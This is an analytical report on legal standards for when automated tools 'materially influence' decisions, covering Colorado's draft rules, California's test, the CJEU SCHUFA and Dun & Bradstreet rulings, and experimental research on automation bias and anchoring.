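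A factor can play a small role in a decision and still determine the outcome. Suppose an employer gives interviews 80% of the weight and a tool's score 20%. Ana gets 80 in the interview and 60 from the tool, for a total of 76.0. Ben gets 78 and 70, for a total of 76.4, and is hired. Without the tool, Ana would have got the job. A 20% weight is not trifling, so the score would count under Standard 1. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interviews played a significantly larger role, even though the score decided who was hired.

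Standard 1's evidence comes closer to measuring influence. If a manager records "reject" before the tool's output appears, and then rejects the applicant, the output probably changed nothing in that case. Laboratory researchers need the same kind of record to calculate how often people switch to a machine's answer. The record is less useful when the tool has already chosen which documents the manager reads, because the manager's first judgement then depends on the tool's selection.

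Standard 1 lists "did not view" as evidence against the presumption, which could cause trouble when a tool screens CVs. A manager who receives only the ten CVs that passed the screen may never view the ranking behind them. The presumption covers this case because the tool screened what the manager saw, but the manager's failure to view the ranking would still count as evidence against it. The rule would work better if that evidence counted only when the output had not been used for screening.

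Standard 2's evidence is about the quality of the human's work. A manager can read and understand the whole file, have full authority to decide, and still reject a borderline applicant because of a low score. Since a borderline file supports either decision, the rejection will also be consistent with the other information. The employer could then rebut the presumption in the cases where a score is most likely to matter.

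Standard 2 also doesn't specify whether the "other information" may come from a second tool. If it may, an employer with two screening tools could cite each one's score to show that the other played a small role. Standard 1 handles this better, because showing that another factor mattered more is not enough to exempt an output. Under either standard, the presumption initially applies to both tools, so neither is exempt merely because the other would have led to the same rejection.

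### The October draft and the comments

The attorney general's office issued an interim draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the draft adopts Standard 2 and keeps the presumption, including the condition that the output be consistent with the outcome. According to Crenshaw, the evidence that rebuts the presumption now includes consistently applied hard cut-offs and other contemporaneous evidence, as well as independent review of substantial information.

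Business groups had asked for much of this. AFSA (2026), which represents lenders, wanted Standard 2 with an added reference to documented cut-offs for delinquency, bankruptcy or credit scores. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry association, also preferred a strengthened Standard 2 and asked the state to recognise that automatically sorting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. CTA, a technology trade group, wanted to exempt any tool if a human with override authority independently reviews its output.

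A cut-off is good evidence when it is separate from the tool. If a bank refuses everyone who is currently bankrupt, an AI score can't change the outcome for a bankrupt applicant, and the bank can prove this from its written rule. But a credit score is often itself the output of an algorithm. If the bank refuses everyone whose score is below 600, its written rule only sets how it uses that output. Standard 1 addresses this by requiring "other" dispositive factors. A final rule that accepted any consistent cut-off could let a deployer rebut the presumption by showing that it always follows the tool's output.

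In October, the privacy organisation EPIC and two allied groups called the proposed rules a positive step, but told the attorney general that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. Standard 2 seems open to that criticism, because a deployer could rebut the presumption largely with training records, job descriptions and a well-kept file.

Either choice could also face a challenge based on the statute. "De minimis" ordinarily means trifling, so a court might doubt that a factor can be de minimis just because it is not substantial. Business groups, by contrast, complain that presuming an output influenced a decision because the two are consistent ignores the statute's requirement that the output affect the outcome.

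The attorney general does not appear to have published final rules as of early December 2026. The Act requires rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, but a rule on "materially influence" is optional. Without that rule, deployers would have to apply the two-part definition with no presumption or list of evidence.

### Correlation and causation

Crenshaw objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". It applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds, so it applies more often when the tool is more accurate. The Chamber thinks this penalizes accuracy and makes human review less worthwhile.

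The objection is right that a decision's consistency with a tool's output doesn't show that the tool changed the decision. Suppose an employer's tool recommends rejecting 200 of 1,000 applicants, and managers reject those 200 but would have done so without it. The presumption applies to all 200 rejections, although the tool changed none. At a second employer, managers follow the tool in rejecting 200 people, 60 of whom they would otherwise have kept. The presumption again applies to all 200. Consistency is agreement in a single case, so it has the same weakness as an agreement rate.

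A defender of the presumption can accept all of this, because a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence when nobody yet knows whether the output caused the decision. The rejected applicant can't see the managers' notes or the decisions on other applicants, and the attorney general has to ask for them. The employer already has these records and can create better ones, for example by having managers record a view before they open the tool. Those records would then clear the first employer in all 200 cases and the second in 140, leaving the 60 that the tool changed.

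This is a good defence of Standard 1 but a weaker one of Standard 2. Under Standard 2, the second employer might rebut the presumption for some of the 60 as well, by showing that a qualified manager read each file and that the file could justify a rejection. The employer, which holds the records, would bear the burden, but it would not have to show what the manager would have decided without the tool.

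Standard 1 also has drawbacks. A tool saves less time if managers must judge every application before seeing its output, and a manager who has written down a view may be reluctant to change it even when the tool is right. Hiding the output from managers for a random sample of applicants would take less work, but neither standard mentions such a trial. Standard 1 would allow it as "other persuasive evidence", but under the October draft, a trial from six months earlier might not be contemporaneous. The presumption also concerns one decision at a time, so a trial showing that the tool changes 1 decision in 100 could not establish whether it changed the decision about a particular applicant.

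The presumption also matters because the Act requires few useful records. Deployers must keep, for three years, whatever records are reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance, and the Act's examples are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of mitigation changes. Under the August draft, a deployer breaches the disclosure duty if it cannot explain how a covered tool materially influenced a decision. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* takes this to mean that ignorance will not protect employers. But the duty arises only if the tool materially influenced the decision. Without a presumption, an employer that had never examined its tool's influence could more easily conclude that it owed no explanation.

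The Chamber proposes to delete the consistency condition and use the rebuttal factors, such as a reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent review, as the test. It needs both changes, because deleting the condition alone would widen the presumption to cover decisions where the reviewer rejected the tool's advice.

The August draft's rules on human review would, as a side effect, produce evidence of how much a tool influenced decisions. When someone requests a review, the reviewer should, where feasible, be independent of the original decision-maker, and must work without help from an automated decision tool. The deployer must record how long the review took, what evidence was available, whether the reviewer changed the result, and why. A high reversal rate would suggest that the original decisions had relied too heavily on the tool. This evidence would be rough, since the people who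 request reviews are not a random sample and many will send new documents. Some reviews would not reconsider the case. In the draft's example of a shop credit card, the reviewer only checks that the tool worked properly and that the applicant's score was below the threshold.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a deployer 60 days to correct a curable violation. So in practice the deployer is the first to judge whether its tool influenced a decision, and the applicant may never receive the notice that would prompt a complaint.

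### What the presumption misses

An output can change a decision without matching it. The August draft gives the example of a landlord who charges deposits of $1,500 to $2,500 for flats of the same size. Suppose an employee would have charged a tenant $1,500, but a tool recommends $2,500 and the employee settles on $2,000. The recommendation has raised the tenant's deposit by $500, an effect known as anchoring.

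It is unclear whether $2,000 is "consistent with" $2,500, because the August notice doesn't define the phrase. Standard 1 elsewhere refers to a decision that is "the same as, or consistent with" the output, so consistency must be looser than an exact match. The figures could count as consistent because the recommendation was high and the deposit was above average, or as inconsistent because the employee rejected the tool's figure. Standard 1 treats an inconsistent decision as evidence that the output did not matter. A rule for numerical decisions could avoid this problem if it depended on whether the final figure moved towards the output. That would require a record of the employee's figure from before the tool's recommendation appeared.

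Consistency is also hard to apply to an output that doesn't favour any particular result. Suppose a lender's tool automatically approves 700 loan applications and marks the other 300 as "complex" for a person to review, and the reviewers refuse 120. A refusal is neither consistent nor inconsistent with "complex", so the presumption may not apply. Yet all 120 refusals came from the group the tool selected for review, and some of those applicants might have got a loan if the tool had put them in the other group. SIFMA's request would exempt such sorting from the law. Distinguishing a request for human review from a recommendation to refuse is reasonable, but the label can still determine who is at risk of refusal.

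The presumption works better for a tool that filters people out. In another example from the August draft, an employer's tool selects 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The tool's classification of the other 77 is consistent with the outcome, since none of them got an interview, and the tool screened what the employer saw. An agreement rate calculated from the final hiring meeting would leave out those 77 people, but the presumption covers them. The employer would also struggle to rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review if nobody had opened their applications.

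Even when the presumption does not apply, the attorney general can use the two-part definition to prove that a tool materially influenced a decision, for example by showing that employees set higher deposits when the tool recommends higher figures. But the state then has to get the data and do the analysis, which the presumption would have made unnecessary.

### California's human-involvement test

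California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's but cover fewer tools. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the rules cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must understand what the output means and how to apply it, analyse the output and any other relevant information, and have the power to make a different decision based on that analysis.

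CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, cites California's test to argue that Colorado's threshold is far too low. The two tests differ sharply for the employer described earlier, whose managers follow the tool and reject 60 people they would otherwise have kept. If the managers understand the score, analyse each file and have the power to disagree, California's rules do not apply, even if they never use that power. Under Colorado's Standard 1, those 60 rejections would raise the presumption, and the employer would have no recorded judgement to rebut it with.

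California's test can also cover a program that Colorado's does not. A program that automatically refuses every loan applicant below a fixed income allows no human involvement, so California's test would probably cover it. Under Colorado's October draft, the lender might rebut the presumption by citing a consistently applied cut-off.

California's test is easier to check than a test of influence, since a business can document a reviewer's training and authority before any decision, though the reviewer's analysis is harder to document. A manager who clears 200 files in an hour spends 18 seconds on each, and a regulator could fairly doubt that any analysis took place. But a manager who spends 20 minutes on each file may still adopt the tool's answer every time.

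If Colorado keeps Standard 2, the two states will rely on much the same evidence of knowledge, authority and independent review. In California, those facts determine whether the rules cover the tool. In Colorado, the presumption would apply first, and the deployer would then have to prove those facts and show that the other information supported the outcome.

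## A German credit score treated as the decision itself

Colorado's presumption depends on what a tool's output contributed to a finished decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a different approach to credit scoring, holding that an agency's score can itself be the decision if a bank relies on it heavily enough, even though the bank makes the final choice.

SCHUFA is a private German company that gives lenders information about consumers' creditworthiness. It uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to calculate the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. In the case behind the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her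 the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its contractual partners, who made the decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

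### Article 22 and its three conditions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU reads this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law that provides suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

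At first sight this wording favours SCHUFA. The agency only makes a prediction, and if a bank employee considers the application before refusing it, the refusal isn't solely automated. But the Court applied all three conditions to the score instead of the refusal:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". The Court considered this broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
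- The decision must be based solely on automated processing, including profiling. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden already described it as automated.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Here the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases".

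The Court concluded that producing a score is an automated decision if the third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

The second condition matters most for human oversight. Because the Court asked whether a machine had produced the score, a bank cannot take the score outside Article 22 simply by having an employee sign each refusal. The employee's decisions are still relevant to the third condition, since frequent lending to people with low scores is evidence that the bank does not draw strongly on the scores.

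### The gap in protection

The CJEU supported its reading by considering what would happen if the score were only a preparatory act and the bank's refusal were the only decision. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In that case, OQ could not have claimed this information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She might have claimed it from the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

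If a bank employee had reviewed her file, the bank might not have had the duty either. The prohibition and its safeguards would also not have applied to the score, even though it largely determined whether she got a loan. The Court saw a risk that firms could circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work this way. The AI Act's rule on systems split into several components addresses a similar risk.

This argument does not by itself prove that a score is a decision. A legislature could close the gap by requiring the agency to explain its method to the bank, or the bank to obtain an explanation before using a score. But the Court had to interpret existing law, in which "decision" could reasonably have either meaning, and it chose the meaning under which somebody could answer the applicant.

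### What "draws strongly" requires as evidence

The judgment contains little evidence of how much lenders rely on the score. The Wiesbaden court found that the score normally determines whether and how a lender contracts with a person, and that a low score almost always leads to a refusal, but the judgment includes no refusal rates, lending rules or testimony from a bank. It establishes that OQ's lender refused her after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, but not why. The Wiesbaden court's question to the CJEU already included the phrase "draws strongly", and the CJEU answered on that basis. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law, also observes that the score's status as a decision rests on a factual finding.

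That finding is also a kind of agreement rate, limited to people with low scores. Suppose two banks each receive 100 applications with low scores and refuse 97 of them. The first bank also checks income and existing debts, and would have refused 95 of the 97 without the score. The second would have refused only 30. Both banks refuse low-scoring applicants in almost all cases, but the score changed 2 decisions at the first and 67 at the second.

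The first bank does not "draw strongly" on the score if the phrase means that the score changes many decisions. It might if the phrase means that the bank actually uses the score as its main reason, for example because its software rejects low scores before anyone looks at income. The second meaning fits the judgment better, because the Court wrote of the score's "determining role" in granting credit and never asked what banks would do without it. It also fits the purpose of the right to information, since a person rejected by that software needs to know how the agency calculated the score, even if a check of her income would have produced the same result. On this reading, a score could have a narrow influence and still be an automated decision under Article 22.

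A lender that wanted to prove the contrary could start with its own records. If it lends to 40 of 100 applicants with low scores, the "almost all cases" finding is not true of that lender. The score may still have a large effect, because the lender might have lent to 95 of them without it. Its written lending rules would help show whether a low score leads to automatic refusal, a closer review or no set response.

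Better evidence would be the kind of record that Colorado's Standard 1 accepts, a provisional decision that loan officers write down before they see the score. If they provisionally refuse 95 of the 100 low-scoring applicants and refuse 97 after seeing the score, the score adds little. The lender could collect this evidence without making any loans it didn't want to make.

The agency is in a harder position because lenders hold all of this evidence. It could require them by contract to report how often they accept people with low scores. An average across lenders would not be enough because the ruling concerns the third party that receives the score, so an agency with 50 customers might need evidence about each one.

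The judgment doesn't specify who has to prove that a lender draws strongly on a score, but it restates the rule that whoever is responsible for processing personal data must be able to show that the processing is lawful. That suggests an agency cannot simply plead ignorance of what its customers do, though the rule is weaker than a presumption like Colorado's.

### One firm's status and another firm's conduct

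Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. The agency's legal position therefore depends on conduct it doesn't control. If SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks, and one rejects every applicant with a low score while the other treats the score as a minor factor, SCHUFA has made an automated decision in the first bank's case but not in the second's. If the second bank changes its policy next month, SCHUFA may start breaking the law without having changed anything. SCHUFA must also calculate the score before it can know how the bank will use it.

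One reply is that a credit agency should expect lenders to rely heavily on its score, because it designs the score for lending decisions and sells it to firms that make them. It can also use its contracts to limit how lenders use the score. Another reply is that the agency can avoid the uncertainty by assuming that every lender draws strongly on its scores. It would then need one of the three exceptions for each score. The contract exception might be available, since it covers a contract between the person and "a data controller", which could mean the bank, but the CJEU did not decide this point.

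These replies work well for a large credit agency but less well for a supplier whose customer finds a new use for its product. Suppose a company sells a fraud score to help shops decide which orders to check by hand, and one shop starts using it to refuse customers instalment plans. The company might have had no reason to expect this. The ruling has no exception for a supplier that did not know, whereas Colorado's law exempts component makers in that position. Requiring that the supplier knew or should have known how its customer used the score would meet most of the objection, but it would also reopen part of the gap, because the shop still couldn't explain the score.

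### The duty to explain a score

The gap argument depends on the agency giving a useful answer once it has a duty to answer. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had not done so. A mobile phone operator refused a woman identified as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal.

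An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed CK a better explanation, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued, and the administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert. The expert concluded that the agency should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges within which people get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could verify this information.

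The CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A national court could find it enough for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, she might learn that the same assessment would have come out in her favour if she had been older.

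The applicant can learn from this kind of explanation how her data affected the score, but not how the score affected the refusal. To learn that, she would need to know what the operator would have done with a different score or none. The GDPR also entitles her to information about the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which might cover part of this, but the Vienna court did not ask about it. The CJEU also did not examine how strongly the operator had drawn on the assessment.

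The judgment makes it easier to check an agency's account of its method. An agency that invokes trade secrets must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An authority with the formula and the data can recalculate the score, but it still needs the lender's records to find out how the score affected the lender's decision.

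### German courts and the new scoring law

German courts have since had to decide how much SCHUFA must disclose. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) describes four cases before the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, on whether the agency must explain how it arrived at a score, and in how much detail. The court ruled in October 2026 and, according to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), specified when people can demand information about the scoring method and what they must show first.

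The second point could matter a great deal in practice. An applicant can usually show that a lender refused her, but if she also had to show that it relied heavily on the score, she would need the lender's files. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), a commentary on the rulings, Hubrig (2026) argues that they set a dangerous course and thinks they got little attention because SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model they concerned.

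The German legislature has also replaced the provision that SCHUFA's scoring relied on. The Wiesbaden court had doubted that the old § 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act could authorise automated decisions, partly because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but warned that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would be violating Article 22. A new § 37a took effect on 20 November 2026. In the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), Germany's data protection authorities explain that § 37a creates an exception to Article 22's prohibition on automated decisions, as the GDPR allows national law to do.

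The exception applies directly only to automated decisions, and whether the Article 22 prohibition applies still depends on whether a lender draws strongly on the score. But the authorities have made that question somewhat less important. Scoring outside Article 22 still needs a general legal basis under the GDPR, and an agency that relies on its legitimate interests should take account of the policy behind the criteria listed in § 37a, even if its customers make their own decisions.

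### Proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, likewise describes a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

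These changes concern when automated decisions are lawful, while the SCHUFA ruling concerns what counts as one. If a bank draws strongly on a score, the score would therefore probably still count as a decision under the Commission's version, but the agency could justify it more easily.

The member states have been less keen. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that their first compromise text appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later draft restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article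 22.

The existing Article 22 stays in force in the meantime. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 amendments in the European Parliament, which must adopt its own position before negotiations with the member states can begin. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that position in February 2027.

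## Laboratory experiments on automation bias and anchoring

Whether a lender draws strongly on a score, or a tool materially influences a refusal, depends on how people respond to a machine's output. Psychologists have studied this for decades by giving volunteers advice that is sometimes wrong, or a meaningless number, and measuring how much it changes their answers.

### A simulated flight with an unreliable aid

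In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students use a basic flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right, but that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions.

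Of 100 events, the aid was right about 88, silent about 6 and wrong about 6. Missing a problem because the aid is silent is an error of omission, and following a wrong direction despite contrary evidence is an error of commission. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, found that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same 6 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong directions (65%).

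The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. It gained about 11 correct responses on the events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the other 12. An evaluator who looked only at the totals would see a gain of about 5 and miss that the aid had changed responses in both directions.

The students didn't think the aid was infallible. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, but it actually announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

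Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, yet almost all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found in *Automation Bias* that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Such false memories matter for Colorado's rule, under which an employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, because a manager may sincerely recall checking a file against the score without having done so.

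Skitka also tested whether people notice contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about which engine was failing, and told them how reliable each source was. With both sources visible, the students showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly chose the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges. A written scenario is much easier than flying, but the result suggests that a tool's influence depends partly on what else is on the screen. For example, a fraud flag will probably have more influence if the bank statement that contradicts it is three clicks away.

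### When the tool is silent

Errors of omission matter most for tools that detect patterns, because people can read a missing flag as a clean result. Suppose a benefits office uses a tool to find mistakes in draft refusals, and the tool flags 80 of the 100 drafts that contain a mistake. If supervisors behaved like Skitka's students, they would miss 3 of the 100 mistakes without the tool. With it, they would miss about 8 of the 20 unflagged mistakes, even if they corrected every flagged one. More claimants would then be wrongly refused, although the tool met its specification.

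The result depends on how many mistakes the supervisors would catch without the tool. If they would catch only half, the tool cuts the number they miss from 50 to 20 at most. Either way, the files of the claimants it harms contain no flag, so nothing in them would lead an auditor to the tool. The European Commission's demand for a meaningful human review doesn't help much here, because it is aimed at the discrepancies a system has found.

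Later work also suggests that people have more trouble catching targets an AI has missed than targets it has wrongly reported. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a systematic review by Romeo and Conti (2025), cites an experiment by Matzen and colleagues that found this difference.

### How common the bias is

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. Most found that people over-relied on AI advice, but three found no automation bias and pointed to confirmation bias or selective use of advice instead. A smaller review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In those four, experts did tasks from their own jobs. Three of the nine also had this design, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies paid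 online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and such workers have little reason to check the advice.

This is a fair reason not to apply the student results directly to a visa office, but the pilots' response to the false fire warning suggests that experts aren't immune. Effort also matters outside the cockpit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when they had a more favourable attitude to AI, and when a correction took extra work. A visa officer with 200 files to clear has the same reason to leave a wrong label uncorrected.

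The size of the bias also depends on how researchers measure it. The most common measure in Romeo and Conti's review is agreement with incorrect advice, which can include people who would have made the same mistake without the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, discusses a stricter measure that counts only cases in which incorrect advice led a person to abandon a correct first answer.

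Even the stricter measure covers only part of what the laws address. When good advice leads someone to change a wrong refusal to a grant, psychologists don't count the change as bias, but the tool has influenced the decision as much as bad advice would have. A tool can therefore have a large influence on decisions even when the rate of automation bias is low.

### Arbitrary numbers and expert judgement

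Anchoring research began with numbers that carried no information. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for their best estimate. The median estimate was about 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. This 20-point difference was about 36% of the 55-point difference between the numbers on the wheel.

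Legal professionals are also susceptible to anchoring. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, reports experiments with a fictitious shoplifting case. In one, which Englich (2006) describes in *Blind or Biased?*, the participants were judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience. The researchers showed them a sentencing demand of either three or nine months on probation and told them the number was random. Those who saw nine months gave longer sentences.

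In a second experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. Although 79% of them called the number irrelevant, it still affected their sentences. Englich adds that experienced judges in this line of research were no less susceptible than junior lawyers, but were more certain of their answers. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, found that misleading reference numbers affected the decisions of more than 600 trial judges in three countries, in cases that were also hypothetical.

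The basic anchoring effect has replicated well. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations (Hedges' g), where anything above 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The effect remained large after they corrected for extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept, found a moderate effect, smaller than the early experiments had reported.

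Schley and Weingarten also found smaller effects, or none, when the anchor was a random number. This makes the dice experiments a less certain guide, but it offers little reassurance about software, because an officer has better reason to consider a tool's recommended figure than the result of a dice throw.

Researchers know less about who is susceptible and when. In three replications with 657 participants, Röseler (2024) found that anchoring was robust and that neither a warning about it nor a heavier mental load changed its size. A separate 2024 meta-analysis, also involving Röseler, found that most tests of a person's susceptibility to anchoring are very unreliable, so an office can't use such a test to choose resistant officers to use the tool.

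### Measuring the weight of advice

When the output and the decision are both numbers, researchers often measure influence with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

The landlord's employee would have charged a $1,500 deposit but settled on $2,000 after seeing a recommendation of $2,500. The weight is (2,000 − 1,500) ÷ (2,500 − 1,500), or 0.5, so the employee moved halfway to the advice. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it. The weight is undefined if the advice matches the initial figure, because the divisor is zero.

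The formula also requires a record of the initial judgement. If the landlord's file contains only the recommendation and the final $2,000, the weight can't be calculated, because the employee could have started at $1,500 (a weight of 0.5), $1,900 (a weight of 0.17) or $2,000 (a weight of 0).

Average weights can also mislead. An average of 0.4 could mean that every employee moved 40% of the way to the advice, or that 40% of them adopted it and the rest ignored it.

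A small weight can also change a decision. Suppose an officer refuses any applicant whose risk she rates above 60 out of 100, and a tool gives a rating of 80 to two applicants she had rated 58 and 30. If she gives the tool's rating a weight of 0.2, her ratings rise to 62.4 and 40, so she refuses the first applicant and still grants the second. To calculate the changed-decision rate from the weight, an auditor needs to know how many applicants are close to the threshold.

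### Aversion and under-reliance

People also tend to avoid an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, which is called algorithm aversion. In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn that Romeo and Conti describe, people who knew very little about AI were the most prone to aversion. People with moderate knowledge relied on AI too much, and those with extensive knowledge struck the best balance.

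A person can accept an algorithm's advice in one case and discount it in the next. Romeo and Conti also describe a study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants decided whether to end teachers' contracts. When an algorithm gave a low score, participants were more inclined to dismiss a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch teacher with a similar score. The low score therefore had more influence on decisions about teachers with Moroccan-sounding names, a difference that an average across all teachers would hide.

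How much people say they trust advice is a poor guide to whether they follow it. In one medical study, specialists rated advice labelled as AI lower than advice labelled as human, but relied on it anyway. Some experiments try to separate people's response to machines from their response to advice in general. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares military cadets with the public. Each participant classifies an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then sees a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. If participants change their answers equally often for both, the AI's advice influences them no more than a human's.

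*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, provides the broadest evidence of under-reliance. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54) and better when the human was stronger (g = 0.46). A human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so people with a stronger AI could have matched its performance by always following it. They evidently did not follow it in many cases where it was right.

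That is good evidence that people don't simply accept whatever a machine recommends. But the meta-analysis measures performance, in which good and bad changes cancel out, so a small gain or loss in accuracy doesn't show that a tool had little influence.

### Experiments with language models

Most of the AI in the 2024 meta-analysis was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and found much the same pattern with these more fluent and capable systems. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included the AI working alone. The researchers also checked only a small sample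 of the agents' work by hand.

Language models can also lead people into error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians followed a model's wrong diagnostic advice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes another study, in which clinicians became more confident after using conversational AI, even when it had led them to change a correct answer to a wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no study that directly tested whether the models' fluent prose causes these effects.

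In some pipelines the next step is another program. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies the methods of automation-bias research to a language model that uses a scanning tool to audit software for security holes. It tests whether the model relies too much on the tool's assurances, and whether making the model commit to an answer first reduces this. Such experiments are relevant to the EU exemption, which also depends on influence over automated decisions, and they can be run as the removal test described for the visa sorter.

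### What changes the size of the effect

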